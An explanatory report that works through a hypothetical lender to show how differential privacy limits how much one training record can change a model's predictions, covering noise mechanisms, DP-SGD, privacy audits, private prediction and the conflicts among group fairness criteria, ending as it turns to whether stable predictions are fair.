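# Differential Privacy as a Stability Guarantee, and Whether Privacy and Fairness Can Be Achieved Together

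## What do differential privacy and fairness each promise?

A randomised algorithm has differential privacy (DP) if its output is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced DP in a 2006 paper. In the journal version, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017), they name OnTheMap, a US Census Bureau mapping tool, as the first large public use of a variant of DP.

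Unlike differential privacy, fairness in machine learning has no single definition. Researchers have proposed various criteria for a model's decisions, most of which compare groups that differ in a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) instead proposed a criterion for individuals. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed two of the most common group criteria, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

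A hypothetical lender can illustrate both privacy and fairness. It holds records of 12,000 past applicants, 10,000 from a large group and 2,000 from a small one. Each record contains a person's income, debts, group and repayment history. The lender uses the records to train a model, adjusting the model's numerical parameters until its answers fit the records. The model then answers yes or no to each new applicant.

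### The definition of differential privacy

Removing names from the records would not protect the applicants. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), the standard textbook, describes how a researcher found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymized" medical data with public voter rolls. Publishing only totals would not protect the applicants either. If the lender reveals how many past applicants defaulted and how many other than Mr X defaulted, anyone can subtract to learn whether Mr X defaulted.

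The definition of DP starts from adjacent datasets, which are two datasets that differ in one person's record. A randomised algorithm M, such as the lender's training procedure, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the algorithm's own random choices. The bound holds in both directions because D and D′ can swap places. Epsilon (ε) caps the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) is a small extra allowance. Smaller values are stricter, and "pure" DP has δ = 0. An algorithm whose output depends on the data needs some randomness to meet this guarantee. If a deterministic algorithm gives different outputs on two datasets, then changing one dataset into the other one record at a time must change the output at some step. An observer who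 knows the other records can then tell the two adjacent datasets at that step apart.

The definition of "differ in one record" varies between papers, and this affects the value of ε. The 2017 journal paper adds or removes a record, whereas *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) replaces one record with another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so a pure guarantee of ε under the add-or-remove definition implies a guarantee of 2ε under replacement.

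How small δ must be depends on the number of records. A lender that publishes each applicant's complete file with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy, because one person's record affects the output only with probability δ. With 12,000 applicants and δ = 1/12,000, the lender would expose one complete file on average. This is why Dwork and Roth call values of δ around one over the number of records "very dangerous". Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* that an algorithm can satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality without satisfying pure DP with probability 1 − δ, so the common description of δ as the probability that pure DP fails is not quite right.

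Kazan and colleagues also translate ε into a change of belief. Their observer knows every record except one and wants to find out whether a particular person is in the data. If the observer starts out with probability p that she is, then under pure DP the probability after seeing the output must lie between p/(p + (1 − p)e^ε) and p/(p + (1 − p)e^−ε). For an observer who starts at 50%, the formula gives these limits:

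| ε | Largest ratio of probabilities (e^ε) | Where a 50% belief can end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 48% to 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 27% to 73% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 5% to 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.03% to 99.97% |

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, an attacker's belief provably stays between 48% and 52% with probability at least 99%. At ε = 8, the bound rules out almost nothing. An attacker may still fail, since real attackers rarely know every other record, but the protection must then come from something other than the guarantee.

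An observer can still learn facts about the population and apply them to individuals. In Dwork and Roth's example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premiums of a man it knows smokes. This does not violate DP, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record. Likewise, if people with large debts default more often in the lender's data, the model may reject applicants with large debts, including people who were never in the data. DP also does not hide any difference in repayment rates between the two groups.

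### Adding noise

Randomised response, a social-science survey technique decades older than the definition of differential privacy, shows how noise can protect a person. Suppose the lender asks each applicant "Have you ever missed a rent payment?" The applicant tosses a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has missed a payment says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. For either answer, the two probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so the procedure satisfies pure DP with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

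The lender can still estimate the overall rate. If 200 of 1,000 applicants have missed a payment, the lender should expect 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 800 = 350 "yes" answers. Doubling the share of "yes" answers and subtracting one half gives 2 × 0.35 − 0.5 = 0.20, which is the true rate.

This is an example of local DP, in which each person adds noise to their data before the lender sees it. Under central DP, the lender holds the true records and adds noise to whatever it releases, so applicants must trust the lender with their data. *The Local Model*, part of OpenDP's documentation for its DP software, notes that local noise protects people even if someone intercepts their data, but makes the results less accurate.

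Under central DP, the amount of noise depends on sensitivity, the most that a function's value can change between adjacent datasets. A count of defaults has sensitivity 1, since one person can change it by at most one. The Laplace mechanism adds noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve that falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale of the distribution is the sensitivity divided by ε. Moving the centre of this curve by the sensitivity changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is what pure DP requires.

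For a count at ε = ln 3, the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3, however many records there are. If all 12,000 applicants used randomised response at the same ε, the lender's estimate of the count would have a standard deviation of about 95. The rest of this report uses central DP unless stated otherwise, because a lender normally reads the applications it receives.

The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from the normal distribution and needs δ > 0. For ε < 1, it is enough for the noise to have a standard deviation of at least √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε times the sensitivity. For a single count with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that standard deviation is about 10.6, compared with 2.8 for Laplace noise. The Gaussian mechanism can add less noise than the Laplace mechanism when the lender releases a long list of numbers, because it measures sensitivity by the Euclidean length of the change, whereas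 the Laplace mechanism sums the absolute changes in all the numbers. If one person can change each of d numbers by 1, the Euclidean length is √d and the sum is d. The difference is large for a neural network, which can have millions of parameters.

### Reusing and combining private outputs

Anything the lender computes from a DP output without looking at the data again is equally private. This property, called post-processing, follows from the definition, because any set of final results corresponds to a set of original outputs, for which the inequality already holds. Once the lender has trained its model privately, it can publish the model, change the approval threshold or answer any number of applications without weakening the privacy guarantee for the people in the training data. Post-processing is also how DP leads to stable predictions. It does not protect new applicants, whose details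 the lender reads in full.

Each new analysis of the same data weakens the privacy guarantee. By basic composition, the ε values add up, and so do the δ values, even if each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones. If the lender trains a model at ε = 1 and later publishes statistics from the same records at ε = 0.5, the total is ε = 1.5. For many small releases, advanced composition gives a tighter bound on ε with a slightly larger δ. For 100 pure-DP releases at ε = 0.1 each, the basic total is 10, while the advanced formula gives about 6.3 with δ = 10⁻⁶.

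Group privacy extends the guarantee from one record to several. If two datasets differ in k records, a pure ε guarantee weakens to kε. If each member of a family of four in the lender's data is protected at ε = 1, the family as a whole is protected at ε = 4, so the ratio of probabilities can reach e⁴ ≈ 55. When δ > 0, it also grows, to k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ, which is about 80 times the original δ in this example.

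"Group" here means any k records, not a demographic group. For all 2,000 members of the small group, the bound at ε = 1 would be e^2000, so DP on its own places no useful limit on how their data, taken together, affect the model. Dwork and Roth regard the weaker bound for larger groups as desirable, because replacing a whole population of cancer patients with healthy teenagers ought to change the results of a survey.

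### Private training

The standard way to train a model with DP is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), in the form given in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016). Ordinary training takes many small steps, each in the direction opposite to a gradient, which is the change in parameters that most quickly increases the error on some records. At each step, DP-SGD picks a random sample of records and computes a separate gradient for each one. It then clips the gradients by shrinking any that are longer than a fixed length C to length C, so that one record cannot add more than C to the sum. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum, divides by the expected sample size, and updates the parameters. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, tracks the total privacy loss over all steps. If each record has a 1%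 chance of selection, σ = 4, and δ = 10⁻⁵, then after 10,000 steps Abadi and colleagues' accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier composition theorem. Say and colleagues describe a more recent approach, which tracks a related quantity, Rényi DP, and converts it to (ε, δ) at the end. DP-SGD usually lowers accuracy, and the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists the clipping length, noise level, learning rate and batch size among the settings that strongly affect its performance. Later sections discuss whether the two groups of applicants share the loss of accuracy equally.

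### What the guarantee covers

A value of ε means little unless you know what counts as one record. If an applicant has applied to the lender three times and the lender protects each application separately at ε, group privacy guarantees that person only 3ε. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its final advice on assessing differential privacy claims in March 2025 as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

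Some research on fair learning protects only the sensitive attribute, so two datasets are adjacent if they differ only in one person's group membership. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) describes a company that must avoid racial discrimination but may not collect data on race. A regulator holds the race data and combines it with the company's data to train a fair model, and the company receives only the model.

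Encrypting the race data during training would not be enough, because the finished model could still reveal it. For example, a support vector machine, a type of classifier, stores some of its training records inside the model. If race is one of the columns, anyone with the model can read the race of the people in those records. DP for the race column prevents this, but it does not stop the company from inferring race from other information. If postal codes in the data correspond exactly to race, a private model may reveal that pattern, and the company can then work out the race of its customers.

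Attribute-only privacy is weaker than whole-record privacy because the model may still reveal a person's income, or that the person was in the data. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) uses the same definition and calls it "a relaxation of DP". Two papers that report the same ε do not offer comparable guarantees if one protects only the sensitive attribute and the other protects the whole record.

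### Five criteria and one table

Suppose the lender applies its model to 120 new applicants. The invented table shows whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never finds out.

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 20 |
| Would repay | 60 | 8 |
| Would repay, and the lender approves | 45 | 6 |
| Would default | 40 | 12 |
| Would default, and the lender approves | 5 | 2 |

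Four of the five criteria compare rates between the groups, and the counts above are enough to calculate them.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Large group | Small group | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | 50/100 = 50% | 8/20 = 40% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among people who would repay (true-positive rate) | 45/60 = 75% | 6/8 = 75% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | True-positive rate, and approval rate among people who would default (false-positive rate) | 75% and 5/40 = 12.5% | 75% and 2/12 = 16.7% | No |
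| No accuracy gap | Share of correct decisions | 80/100 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% | Yes |

Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity on two grounds. A lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match, and this can happen by accident when there is little training data on one group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model whenever the groups differ in how often they repay. In the table, a perfect model would approve 60% of the large group and 40% of the small one. That model meets equalized odds, which requires the decision to be independent of group among people with the same outcome. Equal opportunity relaxes this by requiring only that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan, whichever group they belong to.

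The accuracy gap is the difference between the groups in accuracy or in loss, the error measure that training minimises. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) calls the criterion that this gap should be zero "equality of accuracy". Research on DP often discusses the "disparate impact" of private training, meaning the growth of this gap when a developer trains the model privately instead of normally. If the two groups' accuracies were 85% and 84% without DP and 82% and 75% with it, the gap would have grown from 1 to 7 percentage points. In US discrimination law, the same phrase refers to a low ratio between the groups' selection rates, with 80% as the usual threshold.

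Individual fairness depends on more than the counts. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues assume a metric d(x, y), perhaps set by a regulator, that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. The model assigns each person probabilities of the possible outcomes, and it is individually fair if the distance between any two people's outcome probabilities is at most d(x, y). For a yes/no loan, one natural distance is the difference between their chances of approval. Suppose two of the 120 applicants, one from each group, have nearly the same income and debts, and the metric puts them 0.05 apart. If the model approves one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, the difference is 0.3 and the model fails, whatever the group rates are. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues describe justifying the metric as one of the most challenging aspects of the framework.

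The same paper shows that DP has the same form as the paper's fairness condition, with datasets in place of people. DP requires similar datasets to produce similar output probabilities, where the distance between two datasets is ε times the number of records in which they differ. The resemblance is limited because DP compares two training sets, while individual fairness compares two people under the same model.

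### When the criteria disagree

The lender could achieve demographic parity by approving two more of the 20 people in the small group, raising that group's approval rate to 50%. The effect on the other criteria depends on which two it approves.

| Two extra approvals in the small group | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would repay | 100% | 16.7% | 90% |
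| One would repay, one would default | 87.5% | 25% | 80% |
| Both would default | 75% | 33.3% | 70% |

Demographic parity now holds in every row, but no choice of who gets the two extra loans satisfies all the group criteria. Equal opportunity holds only if both loans go to people who will default, and then the small group has lower accuracy and a much higher false-positive rate than the large one. Equal accuracy holds only in the middle row, where equal opportunity fails.

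Part of this conflict follows from arithmetic. A group's approval rate is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, where p is the share of the group who would repay and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so their approval rates differ by the difference in p multiplied by (TPR − FPR). The repayment shares in the table are 60% and 40%, so demographic parity could also hold only if TPR equalled FPR. People who would repay would then be no more likely to get a loan than people who would default.

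A lender that ignored its records and tossed a fair coin for each applicant would meet all five criteria in expectation and have perfect privacy, with ε = 0 and δ = 0, but it would be wrong half the time. How much accuracy a lender must give up depends on the particular privacy guarantee and fairness criterion, so the answer for one combination may not hold for another. Jagielski and colleagues aim for equalized odds while protecting only the sensitive attribute, whereas Say and colleagues aim for demographic parity while protecting whole records. Both describe their methods as private and fair, but no useful model could exactly satisfy both fairness criteria on the lender's table, where the groups repay at different rates.

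## Why does differential privacy make predictions stable when one record changes?

Suppose a woman applies to the lender for a loan, and Mr X, one of the 12,000 past applicants, withdraws his record before the lender trains its model. DP limits how much his withdrawal can change her chance of approval. The limit follows from the definition of DP in a few lines of algebra. It is strict when ε is small, but at ε = 8 it permits almost any change.

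### The limit on a single prediction

The lender trains the model privately and then enters the woman's details. The answer she gets depends on the past records only through the model, so it is post-processing, and the (ε, δ) inequality holds for the answer as well as for the model. Let p be the probability that she gets a "yes" if Mr X's record is in the data, and p′ the probability if it is not. The randomness comes from the noise in training, so p is the share of training runs whose model would approve her.

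Suppose p is larger than p′. DP gives one inequality for "yes" and, with the two datasets swapped, another for "no":

p ≤ e^ε · p′ + δ

1 − p′ ≤ e^ε · (1 − p) + δ

Adding the two and collecting the terms in p − p′ gives

p − p′ ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

If p′ is larger, the same argument works with p and p′ swapped. The limit holds for every applicant, including people whose records are in the training data, no matter which record changes. It also covers models with more than two labels, because "label k" and "any other label" can replace "yes" and "no".

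No one can prove a smaller limit from the definition alone, because randomised response reaches this one. In the rent-payment survey, where ε = ln 3, the chance of a "yes" is 75% or 25%, depending on the person's true answer. The difference of 50 percentage points equals the limit given by the formula, (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 50%.

*Leave-one-out Unfairness* (Black and Fredrikson, 2021) gives a looser limit of e^ε − 1 + δ, which follows from the inequality for "yes" alone. At ε = 0.1, it allows a change of 10.5 percentage points, about twice as much as the formula above. Once ε exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the limit is more than 100 percentage points and no longer restricts the change.

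### How quickly the limit weakens

The table gives the limit for δ = 0. The last two columns show what an applicant's chance of approval can become after one record changes, if it was 90% or 2% before.

| ε | Largest possible change | From 90% | From 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 points | 88.9% to 91.0% | 1.8% to 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 24.5 points | 83.5% to 93.9% | 1.2% to 3.3% |
| 1 | 46.2 points | 72.8% to 96.3% | 0.7% to 5.4% |
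| 3 | 90.5 points | 4.5% to 99.5% | 0.1% to 40.2% |
| 8 | 99.9 points | 0.03% to over 99.99% | under 0.001% to 99.97% |

A positive δ hardly matters here. With δ = 10⁻⁶, it adds at most 0.0001 points.

At ε = 1, changing one record can shift an applicant's chance of approval by at most 46.2 percentage points, and a shift that large is possible only between 26.9% and 73.1%. An applicant with a 2% chance cannot rise above 5.4%. At ε = 3, changing one record could in principle turn a near-certain approval into a near-certain refusal.

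The limit also weakens when several records change. By group privacy, ten changed records at ε = 0.1 count as one changed record at ε = 1, so the limit goes back up to 46.2 points. Thirty changed records, just 0.25% of the lender's data, raise it to 90.5 points. If ε = 1 covers only adding or removing a record, replacing one counts as ε = 2, and the limit is 76.2 points.

The privacy parameter ε also limits membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether Mr X's record was in the training data. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts at even odds can become at most 73% certain that it was. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) also derives this limit. Doubling that probability and subtracting one gives 46%, which is the most a prediction can change when one record changes.

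The worst-case guarantee is therefore strong only for small ε. According to *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026), developers often choose large values, up to ε = 20, to preserve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) reports that the best accuracy of private training is 72.3% for ε = 1, while ordinary training exceeds 99%.

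### What audits find at larger ε

Predictions may change much less than a weak limit allows. Privacy audits test how much influence a record actually has. The auditor plants a conspicuous record, or canary, in some training runs, leaves it out of others, and tries to tell the two kinds of run apart. If a test flags 40% of the runs with the canary and 2% of the runs without it, the ratio is 20, so ε must be at least ln 20 ≈ 3.0 (ignoring δ). A better test might find a larger ratio, which would raise this lower bound.

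Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, audited DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their auditor sees the noisy gradient at every training step and plants 5,000 canaries in a single run. It gave a lower bound on ε of 6.65, compared with 4.70 and 3.33 for two earlier single-run methods. The claimed bound is therefore fairly close to the real privacy loss against an observer with this much access. The audit also caught programming mistakes. When the researchers deliberately scaled the noise for half the true clipping length, the real ε rose to about 22, and the audit showed it was at least 15.8.

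An audited ε of 6.65 can come from a small change in the probability of a rare event, so it does not show that someone's chance of approval moved by 99 points. With δ = 10⁻⁵, a rise from 0.001% to 0.8%, a ratio of about 770, would be enough. Agrawal and colleagues' model of the canary scores gives a better idea of the largest change. They treat the total signal from a canary as normally distributed, with a mean of zero if the canary is absent. With the training settings they list, the mean is about 1.56 standard deviations higher if the canary is present. A cut-off halfway between the two means would flag about 78% of the canaries that are present and 22% of those that are absent. That difference of 56 points is a large change for one record to cause, but it is far less than the 99.9 points that the formula allows at ε = 8, because a single pair (ε, δ) is a crude summary of what DP-SGD guarantees.

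Ordinary records have less influence than these artificial canaries, and applicants see much less than the auditor. The standard privacy analysis of DP-SGD assumes an adversary who sees the model after every step (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, 2025), but a loan decision depends only on the final model.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) audited final models with planted images, called canaries, in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*. For each audit they trained 200 models with the canary and 200 without it, at a claimed ε of 10. The table shows the ε they measured on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

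| Planted image | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image with the wrong label | 0.47 | 2.45 |
| Image altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 3.03 |
| Image unlike the rest of the data | 2.93 | 3.46 |

These figures are well below 10, but they may partly reflect weak tests. Modi and colleagues note that earlier audits of final models came within about 30% of the claimed ε. They also modified DP-SGD to drop the records with the most unusual gradients during training, up to 10% of the data, without changing the formal guarantee. The measured ε then fell to zero or nearly zero in most of their tests. They conclude that either the true ε is smaller than the theory predicts or auditors need better tests.

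The formal ε does not determine the measured one. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on company emails at ε = 4 and ε = 8. Models with the same formal guarantee but different training settings, such as batch size and learning rate, had different audited values. When ε is small, audits have little to detect. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) attributes its inconsistent results at ε = 1 to noise that hides the traces of individual records.

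Influence also varies from record to record. *Gradients Look Alike* (2023) derives separate guarantees for individual records under DP-SGD and finds that many are much better protected than the general analysis shows. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) likewise describes tighter bounds for records with similar neighbours than for isolated outliers. An average can hide this variation. In an audit of language models fine-tuned to write synthetic text, *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) reports that DP reduced total leakage but concentrated what remained in the most exposed tenth of records. Removing a typical record from the lender's data would probably change very few decisions, but removing an unusual one could change more, and the guarantee at ε = 8 offers little reassurance that it won't.

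### Stable losses and generalisation

Limiting how much predictions can change also limits how much the loss can change. In 2002 Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced uniform stability, which requires that the loss on any example change by at most a fixed amount β when one training record changes. For a randomised method, the requirement applies to the expected loss.

If the loss always lies between 0 and B, its expected value is the area under the curve of Pr[loss > t] from t = 0 to t = B. DP limits how far each of these probabilities can move, so the expected loss can change by at most B times (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, changing one record at ε = 0.1 can raise the chance of a wrong decision about any applicant by at most 5.0 percentage points. The argument does not work for an unbounded loss, such as the usual training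 loss for classifiers, unless the lender caps it.

Published results usually give the looser limit. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2015), in *Learning with Differential Privacy*, prove that pure DP gives uniform stability of e^ε − 1 for a loss between 0 and 1. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) uses e^ε − 1 + δ times the largest possible loss, and notes that this is meaningful only when e^ε − 1 + δ is at most 1.

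A method with uniform stability cannot overfit much on average. Suppose past and new applicants are random draws from the same population, and the lender replaces one past applicant, Mr X, with a new applicant in the training data. The new model is trained without his record, so its loss on him is, on average, the test loss, while the original model's loss on him is, on average, the training loss. The two training sets differ in one record, so these losses differ by at most β. The same is true for every past applicant, so the expected gap between test and training loss is also at most β.

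The swap replaces one record with another, so ε must be defined for datasets that differ by one replaced record. At ε = 0.5, the expected gap between the error rates on training records and new records is then at most 24.5 percentage points. Ordinary training can produce a larger gap. Black and Fredrikson trained a neural network on 800 records of German credit data, and it classified every training record correctly but only 75% of new ones, a gap of 25 points.

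*Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) gives another form of the result for pure DP, in which the expected test loss is at most e^ε times the expected training loss. This bound is tighter when the training error is low. At ε = 1, an expected training error of 2% implies an expected test error of at most 5.4%. None of these results guarantees accuracy, since a lender that decides by tossing a coin has no expected gap between training and test error.

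### Reusing the same data for many questions

The argument above also helps an analyst who asks one question after another about the same data. Suppose the lender records 1,000 coin tosses for each of its 12,000 past applicants and checks, for each toss, whether heads is slightly more or slightly less common among applicants who repaid. It then predicts repayment by a majority vote of the tosses, counting each in the direction that fitted the data. If half the applicants repaid, this rule will be right for about 59% of past applicants and 50% of new ones. Each answer was nearly accurate, but the rule combined all of them and so picked up chance patterns in the sample.

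If the lender gets only DP answers, any rule it builds from them is post-processing, so the rule is as private as the answers. Its expected error on past applicants must therefore be close to its error on new ones. If the total ε for the whole series of questions is 0.1, the expected gap is at most 5.0 points, whatever the lender asks and in whatever order.

Dwork, Feldman, Hardt, Pitassi, Reingold and Roth (2015) turned this idea into a general method for adaptive data analysis, in which each question may depend on earlier answers. If an analyst computes every average directly from a sample of n records, the number of adaptive questions they can answer reliably grows only in proportion to n. With DP answers, the number can grow exponentially with n. Their result holds with high probability as well as on average, which needs more than uniform stability. Dwork and Feldman explain that, under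 pure DP, the expected k-th power of the test loss is at most e^(kε) times that of the training loss, which makes a large gap between the two losses unlikely in any single analysis.

Wang and colleagues call the chain from privacy to stability to generalisation a folklore observation. The chain does not run backwards.

### Stability without privacy

Some methods are stable without noise. Suppose the lender chooses a list of weights w, one for each column of its data, by minimising the average loss on its n records plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. The penalty, or regulariser, discourages large weights. Assume the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the weights by a distance r changes the loss on any record by at most L·r.

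Let w be the best weights for the original data and w′ the best weights after the lender replaces one record. The penalty makes the total objective curve upwards at least as steeply as a parabola, so moving away from the minimum by a distance ‖w − w′‖ raises the objective by at least (λ/2)‖w − w′‖². This is true for both datasets, and adding the two inequalities gives a total of at least λ‖w − w′‖². The two objectives differ only in one record, which has weight 1/n, so the same total can be at most 2L‖w − w′‖/n. Therefore

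‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2L/(λn).

For logistic regression with each applicant's data scaled to length at most 1, the loss has Lipschitz constant L = 1. With n = 12,000 training records and regularization strength λ = 0.01, replacing one record moves the weights by at most 0.0167. An applicant's score then changes by at most 0.0167, and the model's estimate of her chance of repaying changes by at most 0.4 percentage points.

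Moving the weights by 2L/(λn) changes the loss on any record by at most 2L²/(λn), so the method is uniformly stable. Huang and Vishnoi (2019), in *Stable and Fair Classification*, prove an equivalent bound for classifiers with a fairness constraint. They ran experiments on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. They trained a classifier with a demographic-parity constraint for sex on pairs of random training sets and counted the test predictions that differed. Adding a penalty with λ = 0.02 reduced the average count from 70 to 25 and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5%. Their analysis also shows that when one record changes, predictions can flip only for people whose scores are close to the cut-off.

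The lender's regularised model is stable but, like any deterministic method whose output depends on the data, it is not private. Mr X's record may change the weights only slightly, but no noise hides the change.

A model can make stable predictions and still reveal its training records. Black and Fredrikson describe a rule that gives each new person the label of the nearest training record. If the two classes form separate, compact clusters with at least two records each, removing a record changes no prediction within either cluster. But it can move the boundary in the empty space between the clusters, where an attacker can query the model. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) gives a case in which the loss never changes and the method is still not private. This can happen when a model stores copies of its training records in parameters that it never uses to make predictions.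 A small amount of noise would not hide those copies, because the noise must match how far the published parameters can move when one record changes.

### Noise that matches the movement

In regularised convex learning, replacing one record moves the best weights by at most 2L/(λn). Kamalika Chaudhuri and colleagues used this fact in 2011 to make such models private, with a method now called output perturbation. The lender finds the best weights as usual, then adds a random vector whose probability density falls by a factor of e for every 2L/(λnε) of length. Replacing one record shifts the centre of the resulting distribution by no more than it moves the best weights, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the published weights satisfy pure DP.

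Suppose the lender's data has 20 columns. At ε = 1, the random vector has an average length of 0.33, and the noise in an applicant's score has a standard deviation of at most 0.076. In a typical run, this noise changes her estimated chance of repaying by at most about 2 percentage points. At ε = 0.1, or with a penalty ten times weaker, the noise is ten times larger. A stronger penalty reduces the noise but pulls all the weights towards zero, which eventually makes the model less accurate.

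At ε = 1, the general formula allows any applicant's chance of approval to change by up to 46.2 percentage points, but a direct calculation for this example gives a limit of about 9 points. The noise has to be large enough to hide a change in any direction among the 20 weights, while an applicant's score depends on only one direction, so the score gets more noise than is needed to hide a change in it.

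The distance 2L/(λn) applies only to the exact minimum, so a lender that stops its calculation early must also account for the remaining error. The proof also fails for neural networks because their losses are not convex, and one changed record may lead training to very different parameters. DP-SGD avoids the problem by clipping each record's gradient and adding noise at every step, which removes the need to calculate how far the final parameters could move.

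### Protecting only the answers

If the lender never publishes its model, it may need to protect only its answers to users' queries, not the model itself. Dwork and Feldman call this private prediction. The whole series of answers must satisfy DP with respect to the training data.

The simplest method is to add noise to each answer. In the example above, replacing a record changes an applicant's score by at most 0.0167, so Laplace noise with scale 0.0167 is enough for a single answer at ε = 1. Its standard deviation is 0.024, about a third as large as with output perturbation.

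Dwork and Feldman's second method works with any learning algorithm. The lender splits its records into r separate parts, trains an ordinary model on each, and lets the models vote. It then answers "yes" with probability e^(εv/2)/(1 + e^(εv/2)), where v is the number of "yes" votes minus the number of "no" votes. One record affects only one model, so changing it can change v by at most 2, which makes the answer ε-private. The prediction is most stable when the models agree. At ε = 1, if the vote is 20 to 7 for "yes", one changed record can lower the probability of a "yes" from 99.8% to 99.6%. If the vote is 14 to 13, one changed record can lower it from 62% to 38%.

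Dwork and Feldman show that if a perfect rule exists, 6·ln(4/α)/ε models are enough for an error rate of α, provided each model is accurate enough. For an error rate of 5% at ε = 1, that is 27 models, and the lender could train each on 444 records. Private prediction can also need far less data than private training. For example, under pure DP, the number of records needed to learn a simple cut-off, such as "approve anyone with an income above a", grows with the number of possible incomes for private training but not for private prediction.

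Each answer weakens the overall guarantee. If the lender wants a total ε of 1 and uses 0.01 for each answer, it can answer 100 queries under basic composition and about 340 under advanced composition with δ = 10⁻⁶. But at ε = 0.01 per answer, the voting method needs 2,630 models, which leaves fewer than five records per model. The total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so twice as much data allows about four times as many answers.

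*Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) shows that the number of queries that can be answered privately from n training records scales as (n/d)², ignoring constant factors, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the model's rules can be. It also proves that a system that answers unlimited queries from its original training data alone needs as much data as private training. The paper proposes avoiding this with a system that keeps learning from the queries, so it must also protect the people who send them.

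The ε for an applicant's own answer limits how much one changed record can move her chance of approval, while the total ε limits the privacy loss to someone who sees all the answers. If the lender uses ε = 0.1 for each of 340 answers, one changed record can move any applicant's chance by at most 5.0 percentage points, even though the total ε is about 13.

In *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, van der Maaten and Hannun (2020) found in experiments that private training gave better results than private prediction in a wide range of settings, even when the developer released only predictions. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* reports that the accuracy of DP prediction falls to the level of random guessing as the number of queries grows towards a million. Developers therefore mostly use DP prediction to label a modest number of public examples, then train a new model on those examples.

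The same paper applies PAC privacy, a weaker guarantee that Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas introduced in 2023, to private prediction. PAC privacy limits an attacker's success when the training set is drawn at random, whereas DP covers every pair of adjacent datasets. The system adds very little noise to predictions that are stable across possible training sets. It reaches 87.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and can answer about 477 million queries before its limit on membership inference matches that of DP at ε = 1.

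## Is a stable prediction a fair one?

Suppose the lender refuses the woman from the previous section, although her finances are in good order. She learns that it would have approved her if Mr X, whom she has never met, had not been among its past applicants. Black and Fredrikson argue that such a decision is unfair because it is arbitrary, since it depends on whether a stranger applied and nothing in her own application explains it. Demographic parity and individual fairness compare her treatment with other people's, but this complaint would hold even if she were the only current applicant.

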